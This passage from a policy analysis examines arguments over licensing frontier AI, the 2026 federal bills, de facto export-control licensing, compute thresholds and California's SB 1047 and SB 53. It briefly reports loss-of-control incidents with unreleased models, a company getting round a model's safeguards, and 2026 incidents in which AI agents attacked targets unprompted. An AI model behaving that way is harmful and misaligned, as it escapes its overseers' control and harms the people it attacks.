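Howard's alternative was to regulate how people use models, because a model "cannot cause harm without being used". This has become harder to defend. In their September 2026 letter, ARI and its co-signatories complained that companies had not been fully open about "loss-of-control incidents with unreleased models". Howard could count laboratory tests as use, but then the law would have to regulate work inside the laboratory before the company sells anything, which is much of what he opposed.

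### A shield against lawsuits

Sarah Myers West, managing director of the AI Now Institute, feared that licensing would be too weak. She told *The Verge* it might become a "superficial checkbox exercise". A company would list the known harms, get its licence and carry on with "business as usual", without facing real liability when a system went wrong. She thought talk of hypothetical future systems also let executives postpone accountability.

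West's conclusion holds only if courts or legislators accept the licence as a defence. American medical law shows both outcomes. The Supreme Court held in 2008 that full federal approval of a medical device blocks many lawsuits over its safety, but a year later it let a patient sue a drug company over a warning label that the same agency had approved. The Blumenthal-Hawley framework took the second approach by calling for lawsuits as well as licences, so West's objection applies better to Altman's proposal, which did not mention liability. She was right, though, to be suspicious of a regulator that checks paperwork and never refuses anyone a licence.

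### Lessons from radio

Tom Wheeler chaired the Federal Communications Commission, which oversees more than three million licences to use radio frequencies, from 2013 to 2017. Drawing on that experience, he called licensing "anti-competitive" in the 2024 Brookings article. He argued that licences limit competition, so the holders make more money, which they use to gain political influence and shed the duties that came with the licence. Broadcasters, for example, were once expected to promote fairness and a variety of voices, but the industry persuaded the government to relax or abolish many of those expectations. Wheeler concluded that AI licences would enrich the companies that held them.

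The comparison is imperfect because two radio stations in the same town cannot share a frequency, so the commission has to turn somebody away, while an AI regulator could license every applicant that passed. Wheeler recognised that AI models are not scarce in this way, and used the point to argue that unlicensed models would be everywhere. He compared them to a pirate radio station his agency shut down in a Brooklyn attic, which consisted of a laptop and a transmitter.

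Unlike the accelerationists, Wheeler wanted to keep most of Altman's proposal. He called it "two-thirds of the right idea", because it included safety standards and a new federal agency to enforce them. He objected to giving licences to a handful of large developers and leaving everyone else alone. His model was the regulation of the Tickle Me Elmo toy, which had to meet the commission's limits on radio signals. The commission did not tell the manufacturer how to design the toy. But a toy that exceeds those limits cannot be sold, so Wheeler's standards differ less from a release licence than he suggested.

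### Investors and companies against licensing

In his June 2023 essay, Andreessen compared supporters of AI regulation to the alliance behind Prohibition. Sincere "Baptists" believed that alcohol was destroying society, and "bootleggers" made money when the ban removed their legal competitors. He put executives who wanted AI licences among the bootleggers and accused them of seeking a government-protected cartel. He argued that large companies should be free to build AI as fast as they can but should not be protected from competition by start-ups or open-source developers.

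His firm invests in start-ups, so he had a commercial reason to oppose the cartel, just as Altman may have had one to want it. The argument also depends on the danger being too small to justify any loss of competition. Bolt (2026) makes this premise explicit in *Congress Wants to Hand Big AI a Government-Protected Monopoly*, which asks readers to "set aside the apocalypse talk" and imagine AI as another tool that people learn to use. In that future, audits and federal approvals would mainly protect Anthropic, OpenAI and other leaders from competition. Someone who expects models to help build biological weapons would have to weigh the loss of competition against the deaths a licence might prevent.

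Large companies also objected to licensing. IBM's Christina Montgomery, testifying beside Altman, urged senators to regulate particular uses of AI, and IBM later opposed a licensing regime. LeCun, then at Meta, accused Altman, Amodei and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis of lobbying to capture the industry's regulation. Meta was giving away its Llama models at the time, and requiring a licence to release models would have threatened that strategy more than OpenAI's.

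### Did companies want the licences they asked for?

The capture argument combines a claim about effects with a claim about motives. Suppose a licence application costs $20 million. That is 22 per cent of Tern's revenue over the past three years but only 0.2 per cent of the revenue of a company that has earned $10 billion, so the fee would favour established companies. But it is only 1 per cent of the $2 billion Tern has spent on AI, and a company that can afford to train a frontier model can afford the application too. A long wait would hurt Tern more than the fee, because Tern needs its new model to earn money, while a larger rival can rely on income from its existing products until the regulator replies.

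OpenAI later opposed measures close to licensing, which counts against the claim that it wanted a licence to shut out competitors. In 2024 it opposed California's SB 1047, which some critics saw as a licence in disguise. In May 2025 Altman told senators that requiring government approval before a release would be "disastrous". The political mood had changed too. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* contrasts the period when OpenAI advocated licensing with a later period when the federal government was trying to stop states from regulating frontier AI.

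In June 2026, OpenAI partly returned to its earlier position by publishing a blueprint for federal law under which private assessors would evaluate models before release and developers would have no blanket exemption from liability for severe harms. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found gaps in the details. According to the paper, the assessment requirement would be only as strong as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the small Commerce Department office that tests models. With only about five frontier labs to assess, the government might do the work faster and more independently than a new private industry. The blueprint also stated liability as a single principle, without saying how a court would apply it.

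Anthropic's draft bill drew a similar complaint. Safety advocates widely criticised it, according to Hashim, who thought it might use up the opportunity for stronger legislation. Gold (2026), in *Anthropic’s leaked AI bill sparks backlash*, described the company as suddenly on the defensive despite its reputation for promoting safety.

This record fits the cartel theory badly. It better fits another self-interested pattern, in which companies support strict rules while these are hypothetical and seek gentler ones when legislators start writing. Altman may also have changed his mind, since by 2025 he was more worried about losing to China. Congress should refuse companies a licence if they were seeking a cartel, but if they were trying to avoid a demanding law, it should write that law without letting them choose the terms.

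### Cars, medicines, aircraft and reactors

Supporters reply that governments routinely inspect dangerous products before the public can buy them. In *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) compares AI models to cars, medicines and nuclear energy. Anderljung and colleagues also used aviation and medicines as precedents.

Cars are a poor example of American licensing, because a carmaker certifies for itself that a new model meets federal safety standards, and the government may test the car afterwards and order a recall. That system is closer to what Wheeler wanted. Medicines are a better example, because a company cannot sell a new drug until the Food and Drug Administration approves it. But a drug trial can measure the effect on one disease in a defined group of patients, whereas a general-purpose model has no fixed list of uses and its users may modify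 it after approval. Delay is another problem. Sexton admits that the agency can take years to act, and cites its approval in June 2026 of a sunscreen ingredient that Europeans and Asians had used for years. AI companies release new frontier models every few months.

Aviation shows the risk of relying on companies to check their own products. The Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing employees do much of the safety certification of the 737 MAX. Two of the aircraft crashed within five months, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. The crashes are an argument for changing who does the checking, and few people concluded from them that certification should be abolished.

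A reactor needs a large site and a supply of nuclear fuel for as long as it runs, so an unlicensed one is hard to hide. A large AI model needs an enormous data centre for training, but people with a copy can run it on much less hardware. Accelerationists can also cite nuclear power as a warning about licensing. In 2012 American regulators approved construction of new reactors for the first time since 1978. The gap shows that a country with a licensing system can go decades without building much, but it does not prove that licensing stopped the industry, because high building costs and weak demand were partly responsible.

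A more basic difference between aircraft and AI is that inspectors know how to tell whether an aircraft is safe. The Washington Examiner opinion article *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* argues that adequate tests for AI do not exist yet. Experts can learn a great deal by attacking a model, but they cannot say when they have tested it enough to call it safe. The article proposes that the government license private verifiers, whose competition would attract money and talent to research on testing. Until testing improves, an approved model might still be dangerous, and a regulator could find a reason to refuse almost any applicant.

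### Licensing without a law

In 2026 the United States introduced something close to AI licensing without a vote in Congress. President Trump's executive order of 2 June stated that it did not authorise mandatory licensing of new AI models. Ten days later the Commerce Department used export-control powers to cut off public access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), sent by members of Congress, described this as imposing a licence requirement on public distribution.

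OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and waited until July for approval of a broad launch. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), from the Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democrats, calls the arrangement voluntary in name only. It gives a hypothetical example of abuse in which officials secretly let the Republican National Committee, but not its Democratic counterpart, use a new model before an election.

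Sexton says the action against Anthropic came after another company found a way round Fable's safeguards and told officials who had taken no part in the earlier safety tests. He points out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had similar abilities and faced no such order. At a congressional hearing, Kessler, a Commerce Department official, would neither confirm nor deny a report that Amazon's chief executive had raised the matter with the White House. According to S&P Global, he said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the department's evaluation of the risks. The government eventually lifted the restrictions without saying what had changed.

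The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, argues that officials can extract concessions from any company that needs their approval to earn revenue. They might first require a safety check and later restrict what a model can say, as in China. This argument resembles Howard's fear of an all-powerful licensing board, and the secrecy of the American system makes it more persuasive.

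But Sexton and the Center for American Progress use the same episode to argue for legislation. Sexton wants a mandatory review with consistent criteria, as much transparency as feasible, and decisions that expire or can be reversed. The Center for American Progress wants companies to be able to challenge a restriction in court. In August, Schiff and four other Democratic senators also sent a letter attacking the administration's standards as opaque (Office of Sen. Kirsten Gillibrand, *Gillibrand, Schiff, And Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026).

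### The federal proposals of 2026

By early December Congress had three serious bills on frontier AI, which Hashim and colleagues compare. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. A simple way to tell whether a bill requires a licence is to ask what happens if the government does nothing.

| Bill | Who tests the model | If the government does nothing, can the company release it? |
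|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Private verification organisations | No, it needs approval first |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside the company | Yes, if the model meets government standards |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Private verification organisations | Yes |

The MONITOR Act is the only one of the three with a full licence. Schiff introduced it on 3 December. Three months earlier, in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026), he had welcomed the largest companies' calls for regulation and proposed placing independent monitors inside them. The main objections to his bill predate it. Bolt had already attacked federal approvals as a gift to incumbents, and the James Madison Institute's warning about concessions applies to any official who can withhold approval. A statute would at least give companies published law to rely on,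 which they lacked in June.

The FRONTIER Act licenses auditors instead of models. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, explains that under the July version a new Under Secretary of Commerce would approve and oversee these private auditors. Sexton raised several objections to that version. AI companies would pay their own auditors, which might make the audits a formality. An auditor that discovered an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to report it, and the Commerce Secretary could then suspend the model. But nobody would have to decide before release whether the public should get the model at all.

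The bill also had an unusual definition of acceptable risk. Under the July text from the U.S. House of Representatives, a model's catastrophic risk would have been acceptable if its anticipated benefits outweighed it. The amount of risk allowed would therefore have depended on the benefits a person expected, and an accelerationist who expects AI to cure most diseases could approve almost anything.

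Groups representing industry, civil society and labour opposed the FRONTIER Act's predecessor, the Great American AI Act, according to Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). Capitol Releases quotes a supporter of the July bill, Andrew Freedman of Fathom, who praised it for creating a competitive market of verifiers. The revised bill contains no binding federal safety standards, which ARI's coalition had said in September were the minimum for any federal law.

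Senator Maria Cantwell has released a framework, which is not yet one of the three serious bills. Londono (2026) assessed it for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*. He accepts that a federal framework could be good for consumers and industry, but only if it overrides state laws. A company that has to obey fifty sets of rules may care more about overriding them than about whether the federal rule is called a licence.

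The SAFE AI Act would come close to licensing without requiring formal approval. Government evaluators would work inside companies and test models before anyone deployed them, even internally. Few companies would release a model while the evaluators still had doubts, because the Commerce Secretary could block it. Hashim and colleagues consider the Act the strongest of the three bills. It would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against other people, which answers West's main complaint about licensing. And it would let CAISI limit how quickly a company's models improve, which is some of the pacing Amodei and the July signatories asked for.

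The bill's sponsors are two Democrats and a Republican, Celeste Maloy of Utah. They promise due process and describe the power to stop a model as a "targeted emergency authority" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Hashim and colleagues' main criticism is that the Commerce Secretary could use this power almost immediately, while most of the bill's other measures, including government testing, would take 18 months to come into force. Anthropic has already experienced something similar.

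## What do they say is wrong with regulating by training compute?

Scholars, free-market groups and trade associations have all attacked compute thresholds. Some want the law to cover more models, some want it to measure something other than compute, and some would prefer no law of this kind.

### Counting the operations

A short formula gives a good estimate of training compute for most language models:

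C = 6ND

C is the number of operations, N is the number of parameters (the values a model learns in training), and D is the number of tokens (words and pieces of words) in the training text. For each token, the computer multiplies by every parameter and adds the result to a running total, which takes two operations per parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more, for a total of about six.

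Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a database of AI models, lists the same figure. That figure is almost four times the European Union's threshold of 10^25 and a little over a third of the 10^26 that American laws and bills generally use. Meta would have needed to train on about 41 trillion tokens to reach 10^26 with the same number of parameters.

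The formula is harder to apply when a model uses only some of its parameters for each token. DeepSeek-V3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters per token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Putting 37 billion into the formula gives 3.3 × 10^24, a third of the European threshold, while putting in 671 billion gives 6.0 × 10^25, six times the threshold. The lower figure is the better estimate because it counts the arithmetic the chips actually do. But Sara Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, complained that existing rules did not specify how to count models of this type.

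Outsiders often don't know a model's parameter count (N) or the amount of data it was trained on (D), because companies keep them secret. In those cases, Epoch AI estimates compute from the model's test scores. For models whose compute it already knew, its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. It estimated that Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B took 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP to train, which is above the EU's threshold of 10^25, but the true figure was 7.9 × 10^24. A regulator therefore needs figures from the developer or from the company that rents it the chips.

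### What each threshold triggers

*Training Compute Thresholds*, by Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, describes the duties under President Biden's Executive Order 14110 and the EU AI Act. *SB 1047* (2024) and *SB 53* (2025), both by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, give the details of the state's two bills.

| Rule | Threshold | Main duties above it | What became of it |
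|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (US, 2023) | 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Tell the government about the training, the protection of the model against theft, and the results of safety tests | Revoked in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act (2024) | 10^25 FLOP | Notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, keep the model secure | In force |
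| SB 1047 (California, 2024) | 10^26 operations and a training cost above $100 million, with a separate test for fine-tuned models | Write a safety protocol and be able to shut the model down before training, assess it before release, withhold it if the risk is unreasonable, hire an auditor | Vetoed |
| SB 53 (California, 2025) | 10^26 operations, with extra duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Publish a short report on each model and report safety incidents. Large developers must also publish and follow a safety plan | In force |

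The imaginary company Tern's training run of 3 × 10^26 operations exceeds all four thresholds. But its revenue is far below $500 million a year, so under SB 53 it would only have to file the short report and the incident reports, and meet a few general duties, such as not misleading the public about catastrophic risk.

None of these rules would have stopped a company merely because its model exceeded the compute threshold. SB 1047 came closest, but it also required a judgement that the model posed an unreasonable risk.

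### A poor proxy for danger

Hooker's main complaint is that the number of operations used to train a model is a poor measure of the harm it could do. If two companies each use 10^26 operations but only one then trains its model to refuse dangerous requests, a threshold treats the two models alike. She also found that no government had justified choosing 10^25 or 10^26 over any other number. A threshold is supposed to mark the point at which a model acquires a particular ability, such as helping someone make a weapon. Researchers can predict fairly well how extra compute will improve a model's guesses about the next word, but they are much worse at predicting when it will reach that point.

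Most of her evidence concerns small models that perform well. In two years, the best score on a public leaderboard for models with fewer than 13 billion parameters rose from about 39 per cent to 77 per cent. Llama 3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, easily beat the older Falcon 180B. This comparison understates the importance of compute, because Meta trained its small model on much more text. Falcon has more than 22 times as many parameters but took only about five times as many operations to train.

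*Data-Centric AI Governance* (Gupta, Walker and colleagues, 2024) gives a more extreme case. It compares models that pick out objects in images, a task that can help people assess damaged buildings or choose military targets. A model with 170 million parameters scored 81.7 on a standard test, while one with 3 billion scored 73.4. The paper concludes that regulators should look at the data a model has learned from or can consult, as well as at the model. However, the general thresholds in the European and Californian laws are for general-purpose models, and this test covered one narrow task. The result shows that frontier AI laws will miss some dangerous specialised tools, which is a reason to have other laws for those tools.

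The executive order tried to cover specialised tools by setting a lower threshold for biology. Hooker pointed out that one biological model already exceeded it sixfold without seeming much riskier than earlier ones. A developer could also avoid the lower threshold by keeping biological data to less than half of the training set.

Some of her objections resemble those of scholars who focus on near-term harms. Larger models tend to produce more toxic text and leak more private data, but these problems appear in models trained with far fewer than 10^25 operations, so the thresholds leave out models that are harming people now. A threshold may also penalise developers who serve speakers of many languages, because each added language takes more compute. She wanted governments to rank models each year on an index of several measures and scrutinise the top 5 to 10 per cent. This would have covered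 models already in use, none of which met the American threshold.

Hooker led the research lab at Cohere at the time, a developer that competes with much larger companies. Cohere's policy primer, *The Limits of Thresholds*, drew on her essay and recommended thresholds that change over time, additional measures and clearer rules for counting operations. Cohere may have had a commercial interest in how the rules were designed, but it did not use her criticisms to argue against having rules.

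Heim and Koessler accept many of the criticisms. They argue that more compute tends to improve a model's predictions, better predictions tend to bring greater abilities, and greater abilities tend to bring more risk. These relationships are only rough, so they call compute "a very crude proxy for risk". They defend it only as an initial filter to pick out models for closer examination, and say tests of the model itself should then determine what the developer has to do. They compare this with American pollution rules, under which a certain concentration of a contaminant triggers a full risk assessment, and with the EU's special duties for online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users.

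A filter has to work early, but regulators can use the alternatives to compute only later. Tern cannot get test scores until it has a model to test, and under Hooker's system it could not know its model's rank until other companies had released their own models.

Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* answers the point about small models by arguing that the most capable language models have consistently been those trained with the most compute, so new dangers will probably appear in those models first. This is compatible with Hooker's evidence, since many of her examples are of newer small models beating older large ones. A threshold at the frontier can give early warning of a dangerous ability, but it does much less to keep that ability scarce once smaller models catch up.

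The filter defence also doesn't justify every use of a threshold. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) argues that compute should not decide whether a risky activity may go ahead. A pause triggered by compute would use compute in that way. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which proposes building a "pause button", defends compute as the main trigger because tests cannot account for every risk a model might pose. That criticism of tests is fair, but it leaves a developer no way to show that a particular large model is harmless, whereas the EU AI Act gives developers that opportunity.

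### Getting under the line

*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* quotes Sandra Wachter, a legal scholar at the University of Oxford, warning that the European threshold encourages companies to get their models under the line "without necessarily making those models less dangerous".

Matteo Pistillo and Pablo Villalobos, who wrote that paper, estimated how much training compute a developer could save. Suppose Tern wants the abilities of its planned model, which would take 3 × 10^26 operations to train, but wants to use fewer than 10^26.

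- It could train a new model on the outputs of an existing one, which is called distillation. This can cut the compute needed by up to a factor of ten, to 3 × 10^25.
- It could train a small model and then enlarge it. This saves between 20 and 76 per cent, so in the best case Tern would need about 7 × 10^25 operations, and in the worst case it would still be over the line.
- It could train a much weaker model and let it do more computation each time someone uses it, for example by reasoning at length or trying many answers. Using 100 to 1,000 times the normal amount saves a factor of about 100 in training, which would bring Tern down to 3 × 10^24.

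These figures are rough because most of the underlying experiments had another purpose. The third method also moves the cost to whoever uses the model. A company answering millions of routine questions could not afford to multiply its computing bill by 100, but a hacker who needs one good answer might be able to.

OpenAI's small reasoning models show that the third method matters in practice. Epoch AI thought in 2025 that o1-mini, o3-mini and o4-mini had probably each taken fewer than 10^25 operations to train. OpenAI could not have escaped regulation altogether, because it had other models well above that level, but a company that trained only small models could have.

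Pistillo and Villalobos would close the loopholes by changing what regulators count. Regulators would count the compute used for fine-tuning, the extra training that adapts a finished model, if it exceeded 15 per cent of the original compute. For a distilled or enlarged model, they would add back the compute the developer saved. These rules look workable, because a developer knows how it built its model. Pistillo and Villalobos also want regulators to consider the compute that goes into using a model. This is harder, because the developer may not know before release how long its customers will let the model run, and nobody can easily check once people have downloaded a copy.

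Heim and Koessler disagree with them about fine-tuning. They would count only the original training run, because fine-tuning typically adds about 1 per cent to the compute and many businesses fine-tune the same model over and over. A regulator could instead allow for later improvements by setting the threshold about ten times lower. This would be simpler to administer, but a developer that trained a model with 2 × 10^25 operations and never improved it would have to comply with rules meant for models trained with 10^26.

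Rules for counting training compute cannot do much about ordinary progress in algorithms. If the compute needed for a given ability halves every year, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today will take 10^25 in a little over three years. Heim and Koessler call this natural progress, and a fixed threshold will miss the resulting models even if nobody is evading the law.

Dean Ball, who later advised the Trump White House on AI, was more sceptical in Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*. He thought a threshold was a plausible way to get OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta to tell the government about their plans, but he expected thresholds to fail for any regulation that imposed real costs. He cited OpenAI's o1, which improves its answers by computing for longer, and new methods for spreading a training run across many sites. His argument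 would seriously weaken the case for a compute-based licence or pause, but not for a reporting rule.

Researchers still disagree about compute thresholds. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) found that some support well-designed thresholds, some reject them, and others would use them only with other measures. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) still treats better algorithms, distillation and computation done when a model is used as threats to thresholds.

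### Harm that depends on use

Narayanan and Kapoor went further in March 2024, arguing in Normal Tech's *AI safety is not a model property* that, with a few exceptions, nobody can say whether a model is safe without knowing where and how people will use it. A better measure than compute would therefore not help much, because it would still measure only the model.

Their clearest example is phishing, in which a criminal emails people to trick them into opening a harmful link. The email may simply mention a deadline and ask the reader to click. Everything malicious is on the web page behind the link, which is not part of the model's input. So a developer could only stop a model from writing phishing emails by stopping it from writing emails at all. They argue similarly that most of the questions a terrorist would ask about biological weapons are ordinary biology questions, and that the hard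 parts are getting the materials, growing the pathogen and spreading it.

So they would put most defences elsewhere, such as in email scanners and lists of dangerous websites. They also want companies that host models to monitor and report misuse. They wrote that policymakers had settled on the 10^26 threshold "rather arbitrarily".

The lawyer Cullen O'Keefe replied in *AI safety is sometimes a model property* that some safeguards belong in the model and others in the system around it or the place where people use it, so blanket statements either way are unhelpful. Narayanan and Kapoor had already allowed for exceptions, such as sexual images of children, which a model should refuse to make whatever the user intends. They also said their essay was mainly about misuse and its argument applied less strongly to accidents.

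That limit has become more important since the 2026 incidents, in which no criminal had asked the agents to attack anyone. The context still mattered, because agents without internet access could not have attacked anyone over it, and better-protected targets would have been harder to break into. But rules for customers would not have helped, and Howard's proposal to regulate only use has the same problem.

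This objection appeals to people with very different aims. It suits scholars who want audits of hiring software, since a small program can discriminate just as a large one can. It also suits companies such as IBM, which told the Senate in 2023 to regulate particular uses of AI. Governor Gavin Newsom raised a version of it when he vetoed SB 1047. Anyone who relies on it ought to support rules for risky uses, because otherwise they are arguing against any regulation at all.

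Heim and Koessler agree with much of this criticism. They think discrimination in hiring, education and public services needs rules at the point of use, and that most requirements in a complete AI law should not depend on compute. They still disagree with the critics about whether the largest models need additional rules.

### Falling costs

In June 2024 a coalition of organisations and individuals argued that the cost test in SB 1047 punished whoever invested first. Their *Coalition Letter on California bill SB-1047*, published by the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, said that a company that spent more than $100 million on training would be "regulated in perpetuity", while a competitor might train a similar model six months later for less and escape the law. The letter also said that the cost of a training run is not always clear, so officials would have a reason to search through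 companies' accounts.

The letter was right that the test favours latecomers, but waiting six months would exempt only runs that cost slightly more than the limit. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the computation a dollar buys from AI chips doubles every 2.1 years. At that rate, the price of a given run falls by about 15 per cent in six months, so a $110 million run would then cost $93 million and drop below the limit. A $200 million run would stay above it for about two years.

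The problem comes mainly from the dollar figure in the definition. If the threshold counted only operations, a competitor that repeated the same run later would still be covered, however little it paid. But a competitor with better algorithms could use fewer operations, so part of the advantage would remain.

Removing the cost test would have addressed the letter's objection by extending the bill to more companies, which the coalition did not want. The test also protected small developers. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection cited the $100 million figure to show that the bill's requirements were not onerous. On Heim and Koessler's price estimate, which they call optimistic, 10^26 operations cost about $70 million in 2024, so a developer could have somewhat exceeded the compute threshold without being covered.

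The coalition asked for the bill to be withdrawn or substantially changed. A better threshold would not have won its support, because most of its other complaints had nothing to do with how the bill measured models. It also opposed the liability provisions and feared the bill would harm open-source AI.

### Small companies and DeepSeek

SB 53 has no cost test, but its main duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. In September 2025 the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association objected to this in a joint letter, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reproduced. They argued that the bill should "focus on model risk, not developer size", because small companies can build powerful and dangerous models, "as demonstrated by the Chinese company DeepSeek".

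The expert group that Newsom set up after his veto supported them. It too cited DeepSeek, and it warned that tests based on a company's size could miss important developers while catching large firms from other industries that were only experimenting with AI. SB 53 avoids the second problem because a company must also cross the compute threshold.

DeepSeek is a poor example for the trade associations' argument. Training its V3 model took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, one-thirtieth of the SB 53 threshold, so the model would have been exempt even without the revenue test. To cover it, California would have needed a much lower compute threshold or a test of what models can do. In their letter, the associations asked for "a risk-based framework for all frontier models" but didn't say how to identify those models.

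The letter also made the exemption sound broader than it was. A small developer above 10^26 operations still has to publish a short report on each model, report serious incidents and comply with whistleblower protections. It is exempt only from the safety plan and the summaries of its risk assessments.

Many of the largest technology companies belong to TechNet or the Computer & Communications Industry Association, which may explain why these groups wanted smaller rivals to share the burden. Legislators had also heard the opposite demand, and they raised the revenue limit from $100 million to $500 million in response to opponents, although the committee does not record which opponents asked for that. Anthropic, which supported the bill, praised it for sparing smaller companies.

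Spending would be a better test than revenue for a company like Tern, because a start-up with rich investors can train a frontier model long before it has many customers. The July text of the FRONTIER Act, which combines a spending test with a much lower revenue test, would count Tern as a large developer.

### How many models cross the lines

Models have passed the American threshold of 10^26 operations since Hooker objected in 2024 that it covered no existing model. According to Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), the first in its data to do so was xAI's Grok-3, in February 2025. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, put the totals that April at two public models above 10^26 and about 30 above 10^25.

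By the middle of 2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 models trained with at least 10^25 FLOP and could not rule out 22 more. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had made 19 of the 33. There are therefore far fewer companies than models, which matters for duties a company has to perform only once, such as writing a safety plan.

Forecasts from that year suggest that fixed thresholds could soon cover a great many models:

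| Forecast | Threshold | Central estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, start of 2027 | 10^26 | About 30 | About 10 to 80 |
| Kumar and Manning, end of 2028 | 10^26 | 81 | 45 to 148 |
| Kumar and Manning, end of 2028 | 10^25 | 165 | 103 to 306 |

A regulator could keep the number of new models covered each year steady by covering only those within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far. Kumar and Manning expect that rule to cover about 14 to 16 new models a year. But if the largest run reached 10^28 operations, the rule would no longer cover Tern's model, which was trained with 3 × 10^26, even if the model could still do everything that worried people when it was new.

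Regulators face a dilemma over whether to raise or lower a fixed threshold, and Heim and Koessler give reasons for both. Better algorithms make a given amount of compute more dangerous, which is a reason to lower the threshold. But regulators may need to raise it as cheaper compute brings smaller companies under the rules, or if they learn that models of a certain size are harmless. The choice also depends on whether society gets better at defending itself.

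It therefore matters a great deal who can change the number and how quickly. The European Commission can amend its threshold without a new act of parliament. An earlier version of SB 53 would have let California's attorney general adjust which developers the law covered. Legislators removed that power to satisfy opponents, and from 2027 the state's Department of Technology will instead send them recommendations once a year. The department may suggest replacing compute with another measure, but only the legislature can make the change.

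## What does the record of California's SB 1047 show?

Senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 on 7 February 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. Legislators rewrote it repeatedly in between, and BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 1047* lists twelve versions. Committee staff recorded many of the objections as they arrived, so readers can often see who objected to a clause and what happened to that clause.

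The bill had three sponsors outside the legislature. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund campaigns on catastrophic risk, and Encode Justice is a youth organisation that works on AI policy. The third, Economic Security California Action, cared most about concentrated corporate power, which is also a leading concern of near-term harms scholars. It complained that Amazon, Google and Microsoft controlled the computing power and large models that smaller companies need, and it wanted a clause making such companies publish their prices and stop favouring some customers over others.

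### The promise before training

The California Senate Judiciary Committee (2024) analysed an early version of the bill for a hearing on 2 April. That version covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or expected to perform as well as such models. It addressed only disasters, not harms such as bias in a hiring tool. Examples of these disasters were a biological weapon that caused mass casualties, a cyberattack on critical infrastructure that did at least $500 million of damage, and equally costly damage by a model acting on its own in a way that would be a crime if a person did it.

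Before training a covered model, a developer had to decide whether it could reasonably rule out these dangerous abilities, which the bill called a "positive safety determination". If it could, it would certify this under penalty of perjury to a new state office, the Frontier Model Division. If not, it could still train the model, but it had to guard against theft, be able to shut the model down, and write and follow a safety plan. It also had to hold off training while an unreasonable risk of disaster remained.

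A coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber) called this a "perpetual catch-22", arguing that a developer could not know whether a model was safe before training and testing it, but could not train it without knowing. Committee staff replied that the coalition had misread the bill, because a developer that could not make the determination only had to take the other precautions. The day after the hearing, CalChamber (2024) still described the determination as a condition of training.

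The staff were right about the determination. But the separate instruction not to train while an unreasonable risk remained meant developers had to judge a model that did not yet exist, so the coalition had some reason to worry.

In June, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted the catch-22 complaint about the determination, which the bill by then called a "limited duty exemption". The committee agreed that the exemption was confusing and removed it. Every developer of a covered model would now have to write a safety plan and assess the risks, a result that the critics who complained are unlikely to have wanted.

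### Why opponents saw a licence

In the same June analysis, the staff tried to settle a dispute over what kind of law the bill was: "This bill does not create a state-sponsored licensing regime for AI." They added that it would not ban models above a compute threshold and would forbid using a model only in extreme cases.

That was accurate in that no official would approve a model. The developer would assess its own model, and the state would step in if the developer broke the rules. But the committee's own amendments made the description harder to defend. From January 2028, a developer could not use or release a covered model without a certificate of compliance from an outside auditor, and the Frontier Model Division would decide which auditors could issue one. The Division could also charge fees and, from 2027, change the number of operations that brought a model under the law.

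Until 2028, a company could have released its model even if nobody had acted on its request. After that, it would have had to wait for the certificate. A private auditor would have issued it, but a company that could not get one would have been in much the same position as a company refused a licence.

AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* reproduces the August text, which dropped the certificate. Developers had to hire an auditor every year from 2026 and publish the report, but they could release a model without waiting for an audit. The staff's denial therefore fits the version that reached Newsom better than the earlier version it accompanied.

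The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 pause letter, had asked in April for mandatory audits by state-certified auditors. The June amendments closely matched its request, although the Assembly analysis did not attribute the idea to anyone.

### Copies that other people modify

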